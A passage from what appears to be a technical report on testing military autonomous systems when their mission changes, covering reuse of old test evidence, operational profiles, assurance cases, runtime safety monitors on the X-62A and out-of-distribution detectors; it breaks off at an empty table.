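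Errors in the simulator limit all these methods. Suppose the simulator underestimates the aircraft's position error by 20%. The search would place the camera's limit at 141 seconds, when the real limit is about 126. Another thousand simulated runs would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value. A program that searches for extreme results is also likely to find places where the simulator is wrong, and it might report a dangerous condition that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

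Live tests are therefore most valuable near the point where the simulator predicts performance will fall off. A real flight with a 135-second outage would reveal the simulator's error in this example, while the system would pass a test with a 30-second outage whether or not the simulator was right. Testers should also compare how much simulated and live results vary, as the Department of Defense recommends, not only their averages. A simulator could predict the average position error exactly and still miss the one flight in twenty that goes badly wrong.

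Simulators are probably more reliable for testing navigation than recognition. Navigation errors grow according to known equations, but a simulated snowfield has to resemble real snow in the ways that matter to the recognition software, and often nobody knows what those are.

### Conditions just beyond the mission

Testers must set the range that a search method covers. If they stop at the limits of the current mission, they will miss any drop in performance beyond them. They can't test everything outside those limits, so they need some idea of what users may want next. One approach is to ask operators and planners for a few uses they would seriously consider in the coming years, then note which written limits each use would break. The table does this for the surveillance aircraft, whose current envelope allows GPS outages of up to 60 seconds, wind of up to 25 knots and visibility above 3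 km. The uses and figures are invented.

| Plausible future use | Conditions to test now |
|---|---|
| War against an enemy with jammers | GPS outages of 90 seconds, 3 minutes and 10 minutes; repeated short outages; false signals |
| Patrols over the sea | No landmarks; spray on the lens; wind of 30 and 35 knots |
| Winter operations | Snow on the ground; low sun; visibility of 2 km |
| Following one vehicle | Hard turns during a GPS outage |

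Testers should start with the conditions that several uses share. For each factor, they can choose one value slightly past the limit and another at which they expect failure. The closer test shows how quickly performance is falling. By the invented formula, the position error grows from 9 metres at 60 seconds to 20 metres at 90, so even a small extension of the limit adds substantial error. The further test confirms that there is a point of failure to look for between the two values.

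Project Maven is an example of preparing for a possible mission. According to Manson's interview with The Wire China, the program began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect boats. Officials later demonstrated an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. The work also revealed a problem that had little to do with China: on vessels with only one camera, a single drop of ocean spray could disrupt tracking. It is much cheaper to find that problem before a fleet of single-camera drone boats goes into production.

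Suppliers may resist such tests, since a failure in conditions the contract doesn't cover can still look bad in a report. Labeling the tests as exploration helps. The Department of Defense has a category for this, called experimentation, which aims to reveal unknowns rather than confirm specifications and allows flexible success criteria.

The results can also change which system a buyer prefers. Porter and colleagues warn that optimizing a system closely for one task can improve its performance on that task but make it harder to adapt to another. Suppose one recognition program scores 95% in the planned conditions and 40% in snow, while another scores 92% and 85%. A buyer who tests only the planned conditions will choose the first program, even if the next deployment is to a snowy country such as Norway.

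Testers don't always need to predict future missions, because many different missions push the same few factors past their limits. This matters because people predict missions badly. The engineers who upgraded the Patriot, for example, knew about the Scud and discounted it. Testers could still have left the Patriot's computer on for a week without predicting which missiles Iraq might buy.

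## Deciding which test results still count after the mission changes

When a mission changes, testers already have results from the old one, perhaps from years of flying. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper on driverless cars, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) note that current practice is often either to reuse all such evidence or to discard it, and argue that neither is satisfactory. Testers can instead decide whether the old results still count separately for each thing the tests were supposed to establish.

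### Comparing the old and new envelopes

Testers first compare the two written envelopes line by line, noting whether the new mission stays within the old limit, makes a condition more or less common, or adds something the old envelope did not include. They then trace each change to the claims it affects. A claim is a statement about the system that somebody relies on, such as "the aircraft can fly for six hours". One change can affect several claims. For example, jamming makes the aircraft's estimate of its own position less certain, which affects the locations it reports and its ability to find its way home.

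Testers re-examine the evidence for each affected claim. They can keep a result if none of the changes could have affected it, and reweight results if both missions contain the same conditions in different proportions. They have to set a result aside if the new mission brings conditions that the tests didn't cover or changes what counts as success. They then need to run new tests only for claims that have lost their support, apart from any retesting that regulations require.

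The table applies this to the surveillance aircraft. The evidence is invented.

| Old evidence | What changes in the new conflict | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Engines ran for six hours on test flights | Nothing, if the base is no further away | Keep |
| Landings in wind of up to 25 knots | Strong wind is more common | Reweight |
| Flights with GPS and with brief outages | Outages are more common | Reweight |
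| Vehicle recognition over summer farmland | The terrain and vehicles look different | Set aside and retest |
| Keeping clear of other aircraft in quiet airspace | There are many more aircraft | Set aside and retest |
| No flights without GPS | The enemy can jam GPS for hours | Test for the first time |

Results that are set aside are still worth keeping because they remain true of the old mission, which may return. Failures also tend to stay relevant longer than successes. An aircraft that sometimes came too close to others in quiet airspace will probably do so in busy airspace too, but a clean record in quiet airspace is weak evidence that it will keep a safe distance in busy airspace.

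Testers can reuse more results if they recorded measurements as well as passes and failures. Suppose the old mission accepted position errors of up to 50 metres and the new one accepts only 10. A flight with an error of 30 metres used to be a success and is now a failure. Testers can rescore that flight if they recorded the error, but they have to repeat it if they recorded only a pass.

Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from one version of the system, tested at selected points with specific measures. These need to be compared as well as the test conditions. A result from conditions that match the new mission may still be useless if the supplier has since replaced the navigation unit.

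### Operational profiles

Reweighting requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of condition occurs in a mission. The idea comes from software engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines the profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and recommends using it to allocate development and testing effort. In a later example (Musa, 1999), fax calls make up 15% of a telephone system's work, so they get 15% of the test cases.

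*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an operational design domain as an operational profile without the frequencies. An envelope likewise omits how often each condition occurs, so two missions can fit the same envelope and have very different failure rates.

If testers know the failure rate in each condition, they can calculate the rate for a whole mission:

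mission failure rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here p is the share of flights in a condition, and q is the failure rate in that condition. Each flight must belong to exactly one condition, so the shares must add up to 100%.

Suppose the surveillance aircraft has made 700 test flights, and a flight fails if it doesn't deliver usable pictures with accurate locations. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

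| Condition | Failures in tests | Failure rate | Share of old mission | Share of new mission | Contribution to old rate | Contribution to new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS available | 6 in 600 flights | 1% | 90% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Brief outages | 10 in 100 flights | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| GPS denied | No flights | Unknown | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% to 30% |
| Whole mission | | | 100% | 100% | 1.9% | 5.2% to 35.2% |

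The aircraft is the same in both missions, but its failure rate rises from 1.9% to at least 5.2%. That minimum assumes it never fails without GPS. If it always fails without GPS, the rate is 35.2%. The existing tests can't narrow this range because the aircraft had GPS in all of them.

Dividing all the failures by all the flights gives 16 in 700, or 2.3%. This figure is wrong for both missions because neither has the same mix of conditions as the tests.

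If the aircraft then completes 29 flights without GPS and has no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule, that its failure rate in that condition is below about 10%. The condition then adds at most 3 percentage points, and the upper figure for the mission falls from 35.2% to about 8.2%, if the other two rates are exactly as measured. Further flights reduce the upper figure by less, to about 6.7% after 59 failure-free flights in total and about 5.5% after 299.

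The aircraft's estimated risk can't fall below 5.2%, however many flights without GPS succeed, because brief outages account for most of that figure. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes several ways to decide how much to test after a profile changes. One is to keep testing until the estimated risk returns to its old level, which may take infinitely many tests. Another is to run a fixed number of tests and accept whatever reduction they bring. No amount of testing would return this aircraft's estimated risk to the old 1.9%, so engineers would have to make the aircraft cope better with brief outages.

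The 29 successes are also optimistic for the current aircraft. Without GPS, its navigation error reaches 900 metres after ten minutes, so it would probably fail on the first long flight. Adding another way to navigate would make the successes plausible, but the 700 earlier flights would then come from an older version, and testers would have to check that the change hasn't made the aircraft worse when GPS is available. The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical software so that changes to noncritical parts need only small retests, but this shortcut wouldn't apply here because navigation software is critical.

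### What the calculation leaves out

The measured rates are uncertain. Ten failures in 100 flights with brief outages are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate from about 5% to 18%. Since brief outages make up half of the new mission, they could contribute from 2.5 to 9 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The uncertainty about flights with GPS matters much less, because there are 600 of them and they make up only a fifth of the new mission. After the 29 flights without GPS, brief outages are the larger source of uncertainty, so the next flights should probably test those.

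The failure rate can also change within a condition. If most outages in the old mission lasted about 20 seconds, the position error typically reached 1 metre. If enemy jamming causes 55-second outages, the error reaches about 7.6 metres. Both count as brief outages, but the 10% failure rate was measured mostly on the shorter ones. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, admits the same weakness in a method that tracks how often each part of a program runs. A part may run as often as before but receive more of the inputs that make it fail.

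Testers can divide the conditions more finely, but each group then has less evidence. If they split the 100 flights with brief outages into five groups by duration, each group has about 20. Even 20 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 14%.

A cheaper precaution is to repeat some old tests in the new place. Suppose the aircraft makes 20 flights there with GPS available. If its failure rate is still 1%, the chance of three or more failures is only about 1 in 1,000, so three failures would strongly suggest that something else has changed. Twenty successes would be less informative, since an aircraft with a 5% failure rate would also achieve them 36% of the time.

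The 10% also overstates the failure rate for ordinary outages if testers chose the worst ones they could create. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard correction, called importance sampling, which weights each test by how often its conditions occur in the mission relative to the test program. To use it, testers need to know at least roughly how they chose their tests, so they may not be able to correct results from a search for failures.

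The least certain numbers are probably the shares of the new mission that each condition will make up. Zhao and colleagues list changing profiles as an unsolved problem even for cars, where profiles change because of things like new roads and roadworks. In war, the enemy can also jam GPS on more flights than the forecast 30%.

A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest rate in it. After the 29 successful flights, the estimated failure rate is 1% with GPS, 10% in brief outages and below about 10% without GPS. If the two measured rates are exact, the mission's failure rate cannot exceed about 10% under any mix of these conditions. A commander who faces a capable enemy might therefore prefer to plan with 10%, because the 8.2% estimate depends on a forecast of how often the enemy will jam GPS.

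### How far old tests stretch

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out what failure-free tests can establish when the real mix of demands differs from the tested one. The paper concerns software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, testers ran such a system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The usual statistics assume that each type of emergency occurs in the same proportion in the tests as in operation.

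In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five types. One type is rare and accounts for only six of the tests, or 0.2%. If the five types occur in the same proportions in operation, the testers can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rare type grows to 10.2% of operation, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 4.0%.

The reason is that six successes are weak evidence. They rule out only failure rates above about 39% for that type of demand. When the type made up 0.2% of demands, a 39% failure rate would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but at 10.2% of demands it would add 4.0 points. By a simpler and more cautious approximation in the same paper, the 3,000 tests count as only about 59 tests of the new mix. All six tests of the rare type still count, but most of the others add nothing because they tested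 other types of demand.

An earlier formula, which Bishop and Povyakalo criticize, would have given a limit of about 0.2% in this case, roughly a twentieth of the correct figure. Reweighting can therefore give testers false confidence even when they know the profile has changed.

Adding 300 tests of the rare type would increase total testing by 10% and greatly reduce the risk. The limit would then be no higher than about 0.2%, even if the growth happened in the next least-tested type instead. Adding 300 tests to each of the five types would keep the limit at the original 0.1% wherever the growth happened, but would increase total testing by half.

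The advice to test in proportion to use suits a known and stable mission, but following it leaves little evidence about conditions that are rare today and may become common if the mission changes. Bishop shows this trade-off with a small program that has two branches of equal length. If testing runs one branch 99% of the time and users later run both equally, the upper limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If testing runs both branches equally, the limit stays the same however users divide their time. Real programs contain loops and shared routines that make this balance hard to achieve, but testers can still move some effort towards neglected conditions.

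The conflict also concerns which faults are worth fixing. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults does little for reliability unless people start using the system differently. The Patriot's timing error was also fairly harmless while crews restarted the system every few hours.

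One compromise is to test mainly in proportion to use but set a minimum number of tests for every condition. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that at least five tests for each of 50 rare conditions would add no more than 250 tests to a program of 4,600. But five tests support the original limit on the failure rate only if the condition stays below about 0.1% of operation. They would be far too few for a condition that grows from nothing to 30%. If flights without GPS grew that much, testers would need about 90 of them without a failure to show that they add at most one percentage point to the aircraft's failure rate.

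Reweighting fails when the old tests and the new mission don't overlap, because there is no measured failure rate to multiply by the new frequency. With no tests, Bishop and Povyakalo's method must allow for the system failing every time, which gives the same 30 percentage points as the worst case for the surveillance aircraft.

A different statistical method can hide this gap. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* estimates the failure rate after t failure-free tests as 1/(2 + t), assuming that every rate was equally likely before testing. With no tests, the estimate is 50%. For the aircraft, this would give a mission failure rate of 20.2%. Of those 20.2 percentage points, 15 come from an assumption about an untested condition, even though the figure looks as precise as the others.

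Engineers can sometimes fill a gap in the test results with physics, for example by using the navigation equations to extend results from short outages to somewhat longer ones.

### Moving to an easier mission

Old evidence is more useful when the new mission is no harder than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a driverless car that has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessors are therefore 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter.

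Testers state a few limited beliefs they held about the car before the tests, such as being 80% confident that its failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000 scenarios. They don't have to specify exactly what they believed, which is usually hard to justify. The method then finds the least favourable result across every set of detailed beliefs that fits these statements.

Suppose the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. On that evidence alone, the assessors can be 84.4% confident that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises their confidence to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios are worth roughly 120 summer ones, so each old winter result counts for about an eighth of a new summer one. More winter driving would add little unless the assessors became more confident that summer is no harder than winter.

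The surveillance aircraft is the opposite case, because its mission is changing from quiet airspace to jammed airspace. Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that a jammed region is no harder than a quiet one, so this method would give the aircraft's old flights much less value. Evidence from difficult conditions generally transfers better. If testers had first flown the aircraft through jamming, they would have had a good argument for using it in quiet airspace, although the easier mission might still contain some condition that the harder one lacked.

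### Recording which claims depend on which conditions

Sorting the test results takes much less time if someone has recorded why each test mattered. Engineers can record this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument for why the evidence supports the claims made about a system. They start with a broad claim, such as "the aircraft is fit for surveillance", and break it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with test results, analysis or design documents.

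The next table shows part of an invented assurance case. Its main claim is that the aircraft locates stationary objects to within 15 metres throughout a six-hour flight.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Condition it depends on | In the new conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error is at most 9 m after 60 seconds without GPS | Outage tests | No hard turns | Holds in gentle flight |
| No outage lasts longer than 60 seconds | Records of GPS reception in the old region | No jamming | False |
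| The camera adds at most 6 m | Tests over surveyed points | Visibility above 3 km | Needs checking if there is smoke |
| The aircraft can fly for six hours | Endurance flights | Wind up to 25 knots | Holds if the wind is similar |

In the new conflict, the second claim is false, so the main claim loses its support. Every test result in the table may still be correct, but the outage tests can't support a claim about a whole flight once outages last for hours.

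The false claim is about the region where the aircraft flies, so an intelligence report of a jammer there is enough to disprove it. The people who maintain the assurance case therefore need to hear from intelligence staff as well as testers. They can then narrow the main claim to the first 60 seconds of an outage, or ask engineers for an aircraft that doesn't need GPS.

The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for mission evolution because they can account for changing requirements, though its guidebook doesn't give a procedure for reusing old results. It also advises listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong, and a response to each. For the aircraft, one defeater would be "an enemy might jam GPS", and the response would be "there are no jammers in the region". When the region changes, the response no longer holds and the defeater becomes a known problem.

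Critics object that people can build assurance cases to persuade. The Department of Defense defines an assurance case as providing a "compelling and valid case" that a system is safe and fit for its purpose, but an argument can be compelling without being valid. The writers often work for the organization that wants approval. They begin with the conclusion, look for support, and choose which defeaters to list. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence create only the appearance of assurance unless a sound argument connects them.

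In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They did not examine whether that record supported the assumption.

A change of mission can increase this temptation, because the commander wants the aircraft quickly and rewriting a paragraph is faster than flying 29 tests. Someone could argue, for example, that long jamming is "similar to" the brief outages in the old tests. A separate team assigned to find the weakest step in the argument would be more likely to catch this than the original writers.

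Numbers can make such rewriting harder. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) suggests using cautious statistical limits as supporting claims in an assurance case, and recalculating them after a software update or a change in conditions. A reader can challenge the claim that "the failure rate is at most 8.2% if GPS is denied on 30% of flights" by checking the 30% against the forecast, which isn't possible with "the aircraft is robust to jamming". But even with such numbers, judging confidence in the whole case remains partly subjective, a problem the Department of Defense identifies.

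### Evidence that expires

An assurance case helps only if someone reopens it. Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for the common assumption that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. Their example is an AI system that maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which it doesn't mark as inferences. Over time this stored information changes how the system behaves, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

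A rule that requires a review only after software updates would miss a change of mission in the same way.

The remedies Richard and colleagues propose include rules for deciding which evidence still counts after a declared update, and plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators allow for medical devices. Where tests can't settle a question, they recommend managing the remaining uncertainty by setting conditions for when evidence expires and assigning an owner. They don't specify how long evidence should last or who the owner should be.

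Testers could attach the same information to each important result. A record for the surveillance aircraft might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 10 failures in 100 flights with brief GPS outages |
| System tested | Original navigation unit and software |
| Conditions | Outages of up to 60 seconds, no jamming, no hard turns |
| Expires if | An outage in service lasts longer than 60 seconds, intelligence staff report a jammer, or the supplier changes the navigation software |
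| Review no later than | 12 months after the last test flight |
| Owner | Head of the aircraft's test team |

A result's expiry conditions matter more than its review date, because a jammer could arrive a week after the tests and make the result out of date long before its annual review. The review is there to catch changes that nobody thought to list. When a result expires, the owner has to check whether it still applies, which may take an afternoon or require new flights. Automatically repeating every expired test would bring back the cost and delay that reusing evidence was meant to avoid.

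The owner of a claim needs information about how people use the system and the authority to withdraw the claim. Both can be hard to arrange. Military staff often change jobs every few years, so it may be better to assign ownership to a post than to a person. An owner who expects blame for grounding an aircraft has a reason to write loose expiry conditions.

If the Patriot's tracking results had been marked in February 1991 as valid only for the first eight hours of continuous operation, and a named person had been responsible for them, that person would have had to ask the crews in Saudi Arabia how long their computers had been on.

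## Noticing in service that a system has left its envelope

If a test result no longer applies after a GPS outage of more than 60 seconds, the aircraft needs a monitor to time outages. Because nobody may be watching, the monitor often has to act as well as warn.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance is a monitor that watches a system in operation and can switch it to a safe fallback. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, apply it to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. It works in four steps:

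1. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed, and the monitor reads the command that the network is about to send.
2. The monitor predicts whether that command would break a limit, now or later.
3. A safe command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the monitor adjusts the command or replaces it with a fallback manoeuvre.
4. The network regains control when the danger has passed. Some monitors stay in the fallback until the aircraft meets set conditions, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

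The prediction is necessary because an aircraft can be within every limit but already unable to avoid breaking one. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, the aircraft is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast to slow down in time.

Suppose the surveillance aircraft flies into a jammed area, and its fallback is to turn round and fly out. The turn takes 20 seconds. If the monitor waits the full 60 seconds before triggering it, the aircraft needs another 60 to fly back out, so the outage lasts 140 seconds. By the invented formula, the position error reaches 49 metres instead of 9. To get out within 60 seconds, the aircraft has to start turning after 20. But ordinary outages can also last 20 seconds, so the earlier threshold would often turn the aircraft back unnecessarily. An enemy could also drive it away by jamming for 21 seconds at a time. Haugh and colleagues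 include attacks meant to trigger a fallback among the problems that need research.

This approach is attractive because a simple monitor is easier to verify than a neural network, which might need hundreds of billions of hours of conventional testing, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The fallback still needs its own proof or tests, because it has to work from every state in which the monitor might activate it and in the conditions that trigger it. For example, flying home by GPS is a sensible response to a broken camera but is useless when GPS is jammed. The turn for home also needs checking, because the navigation unit's supplier promised accuracy only without hard turns.

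### What the X-62A's monitors enforced

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests flight software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, and then slowly improve. The limits therefore must leave room for recovery. Hobbs and colleagues explain that they confine experiments to a smaller envelope inside the F-16's full one.

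The school kept these trips when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in a program that ended in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The trips did not depend on how that software made its decisions, so they could still protect the aircraft as the team changed the software.

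A second monitor, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. Guardrails enforced load limits of 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a boundary on the map). A human pilot deliberately tried to break these limits, but the aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits.

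Guardrails does not wait for a limit and then take over. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. The smallest safety margin during the predicted manoeuvre is h, and Guardrails uses it to blend two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises to 1 as h falls to zero, which gives the backup full control. The constant β sets how late this change comes. The backup turn determines how much room the aircraft needs. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the turn's radius is about 2.4 km, and doubling the speed makes the radius four times as large.

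Singletary and colleagues prove that this blend keeps the aircraft safe in a simplified model that treats it as a point and ignores wind. The real aircraft exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Such a proof covers only the limits included in it, and no limit here addressed the rapid loss of speed that occurred in some tests. The researchers suggest adding limits on the angle of the nose to prevent this.

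Both monitors also had a safety net that a surveillance aircraft would lack, since a person on board could take over.

### Limits that no sensor can check

Altitude and load are easy to monitor because an instrument measures them and the limit is a number. The time since the last GPS fix and the running time that mattered at Dhahran are also easy to monitor.

False GPS signals are harder to detect because the receiver never reports an outage. A geofence that relies on the same receiver fails too. The monitor could compare GPS with the navigation unit's own estimate. In the invented example, that estimate drifts by about 9 metres in a minute, so a sudden jump of 200 metres would stand out. But an enemy who shifts the false position by 0.1 metres per second adds only 6 metres in that minute, which is less than the drift. If the unit keeps correcting itself to GPS, the aircraft could be 360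 metres off course after an hour without an alarm.

No instrument measures whether a system is still on the mission it was tested for. An aircraft's sensors cannot detect that a commander now wants ten-metre accuracy instead of fifty, or that a miss would now endanger civilians. People can check for some changes before take-off by comparing the region, task and expected enemy with the written envelope. Engineers can also program a geofence around the region where the tests apply, which would at least detect a move to another country. Neither precaution helps if the enemy brings a jammer into that region overnight.

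### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can cover part of this gap by checking whether a system's inputs resemble its training data. A detector learns what normal inputs look like, scores each new input for how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors in a simulation where a trained program lands a spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, in 20 flights each. With the threshold set to flag 95% of the readings after a fault began, the best detector overall also flagged 38% of normal readings. That share ranged from 1% to 88% depending on the fault and was highest when the main engine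 responded differently from usual.

The same detector was also the slowest. With a stricter threshold meant to avoid false alarms, it took an average of 272 of the 334 steps left in each flight to raise its first alarm. This average counts a missed fault as the full 334 steps. Another detector, almost as good at the 95% setting, needed 49 steps on average.

Small changes are especially hard to detect, though they may still matter to the mission. Detectors are often scored by the chance that they rate a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that most detectors scored between 54% and 59% on photographs only slightly different from the training set. The better ones reached 85% to 87% on larger changes.

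Results also worsen when the conditions around the objects shift. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), three standard detectors were tested on images with shifted conditions. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar objects, they had false alarm rates of 77%, 85% and 97%. A newer method, DART, lowered the rate to 39%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings, so a buyer cannot simply pick the winner of a benchmark. All these results come from a simulator or from standard image collections, so they do not predict a particular military detector's performance, but they give buyers good reason to ask for results from the new conditions.

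An unfamiliar input is also different from an error, since recognition software may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore separate three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. One checks operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and angle, another detects unfamiliar images using properties such as brightness, and the third checks inside the network for signs of a mistake. They tested all three on runway-detection software, using 2,212 synthetic images. The last column is calculated from their results.

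| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Good images wrongly rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Signs of a mistake | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and results on the remaining images were only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple monitors, and better ones may reject fewer good images. The monitor for unfamiliar images was more useful when they degraded the images. It caught 96% of errors in the heaviest fog, although it also rejected almost all the good images. It caught only 16% with a medium level of one kind of blur.

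Looking inside the network could help detect failures on images that seem normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how an image can pass every pixel check and produce a confident answer even though the network has not extracted the features needed to locate the runway. The paper proposes discarding the answer in that case.

### How many alarms are real

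As with the Patriots in Iraq in 2003, the usefulness of an alarm depends on the mission as well as the monitor. If a share p of flight hours is outside the envelope, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share d of those hours and a share f of the others, then

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a monitor on the surveillance aircraft detects 95% of the hours flown outside the envelope and raises false alarms in 2% of the hours flown inside it. The aircraft spends 1% of its hours outside the envelope in the old mission and 40% in the new one. These figures are invented. The last two rows instead use the 38% false alarm rate of Mittag and colleagues' best detector, as if it applied to flight hours. All counts are per 1,000 flight hours.

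| False alarm rate | Hours outside | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 400 | 380 | 12 | 97% | 20 |
| 38% | 10 | 9.5 | 376 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 38% | 400 | 380 | 228 | 63% | 20 |

With the better monitor, about one alarm in three is real in the old mission, and nearly all are real in the new one. But the monitor also misses 40 times as many out-of-envelope hours in the new mission, so an hour without an alarm is less reassuring than it was in the old one.

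The time unit matters when reading such figures. A monitor that checks once a second, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, would raise at least one false alarm in about 70% of minutes. The rates may also change. If snow is harmless but unfamiliar, the false alarm rate will rise in a snowy region even when the aircraft is working well.

Operators have a reason to switch the monitor off in both missions. In the old mission, two alarms out of three are false, so they may learn to ignore them all. In the new mission, the alarms are nearly always right, but the aircraft spends 39% of its time in the fallback, or about 2 hours 20 minutes of a six-hour flight. A commander who needs pictures may see the monitor as the obstacle, even though the aircraft is unsuited to the mission. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a documented case. The nearest evidence is Dario and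 colleagues' conclusion that their monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. Similarly, US commanders in the Gulf War left data recorders off their Patriot systems for fear that the recorders would interrupt them.

A less drastic fallback would reduce the temptation. During jamming, the aircraft could keep taking pictures and mark their locations as unreliable instead of turning for home. Analysts might recognize a bridge in a picture and work out the location themselves.

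### Testing and logging after acceptance

Post-acceptance testing is testing and monitoring that continue after a system is accepted for use. The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to need it because testing before delivery is rarely complete. The department recommends continuous monitoring of systems in service, regular trials in realistic scenarios and continued attacks by red teams. These measures take staff and money, can disrupt operations, and produce data that an enemy would want.

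Ordinary flights can supply some of the evidence without a separate test. Whenever genuine GPS returns after an outage, the aircraft can compare its own estimate with the true position. After a 40-second outage, the error should be about 4 metres. If the log shows 12 metres, the navigation unit is not performing as specified.

Alarm counts can also reveal a change of mission that no single alarm would. In the old mission, the better monitor should raise alarms in about 3 of every 100 flight hours. If hours are independent, the chance of alarms in 8 or more of those hours is only about 1%. In the new mission, the count would typically reach 8 after about 20 hours. Real outages come in clusters, so a review threshold of 8 would sometimes be crossed by chance, but a needless review does little harm. Some changes are too gradual for a short-term count to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection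 for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot, and recommends comparing data over several timescales.

Like testers, reviewers need a record of the system's internal decisions to explain a failure. The department calls this logging cognitive instrumentation, and it covers the sensor data, how the software interpreted the data and how it reached its decision. Haugh and colleagues warn that a complete record is too complex to understand, while a small selection may not explain anything. The department adds that the volume of data can be overwhelming and that resources for this logging are lacking.

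A partial solution is to keep a summary log of the whole flight and save full detail only around alarms. At a hypothetical 10 megabytes per second, full detail for a six-hour flight takes up 216 gigabytes, while two minutes around each of three alarms take up 3.6 gigabytes. The aircraft should also save full detail for some randomly chosen minutes, because recordings triggered by alarms don't cover failures that the monitor missed.

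The department's guidance on post-acceptance testing does not specify who should review the logs or what should send a system back for testing. A plan for the surveillance aircraft might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Record | Reviewer | Finding that sends the aircraft back for testing |
|---|---|---|
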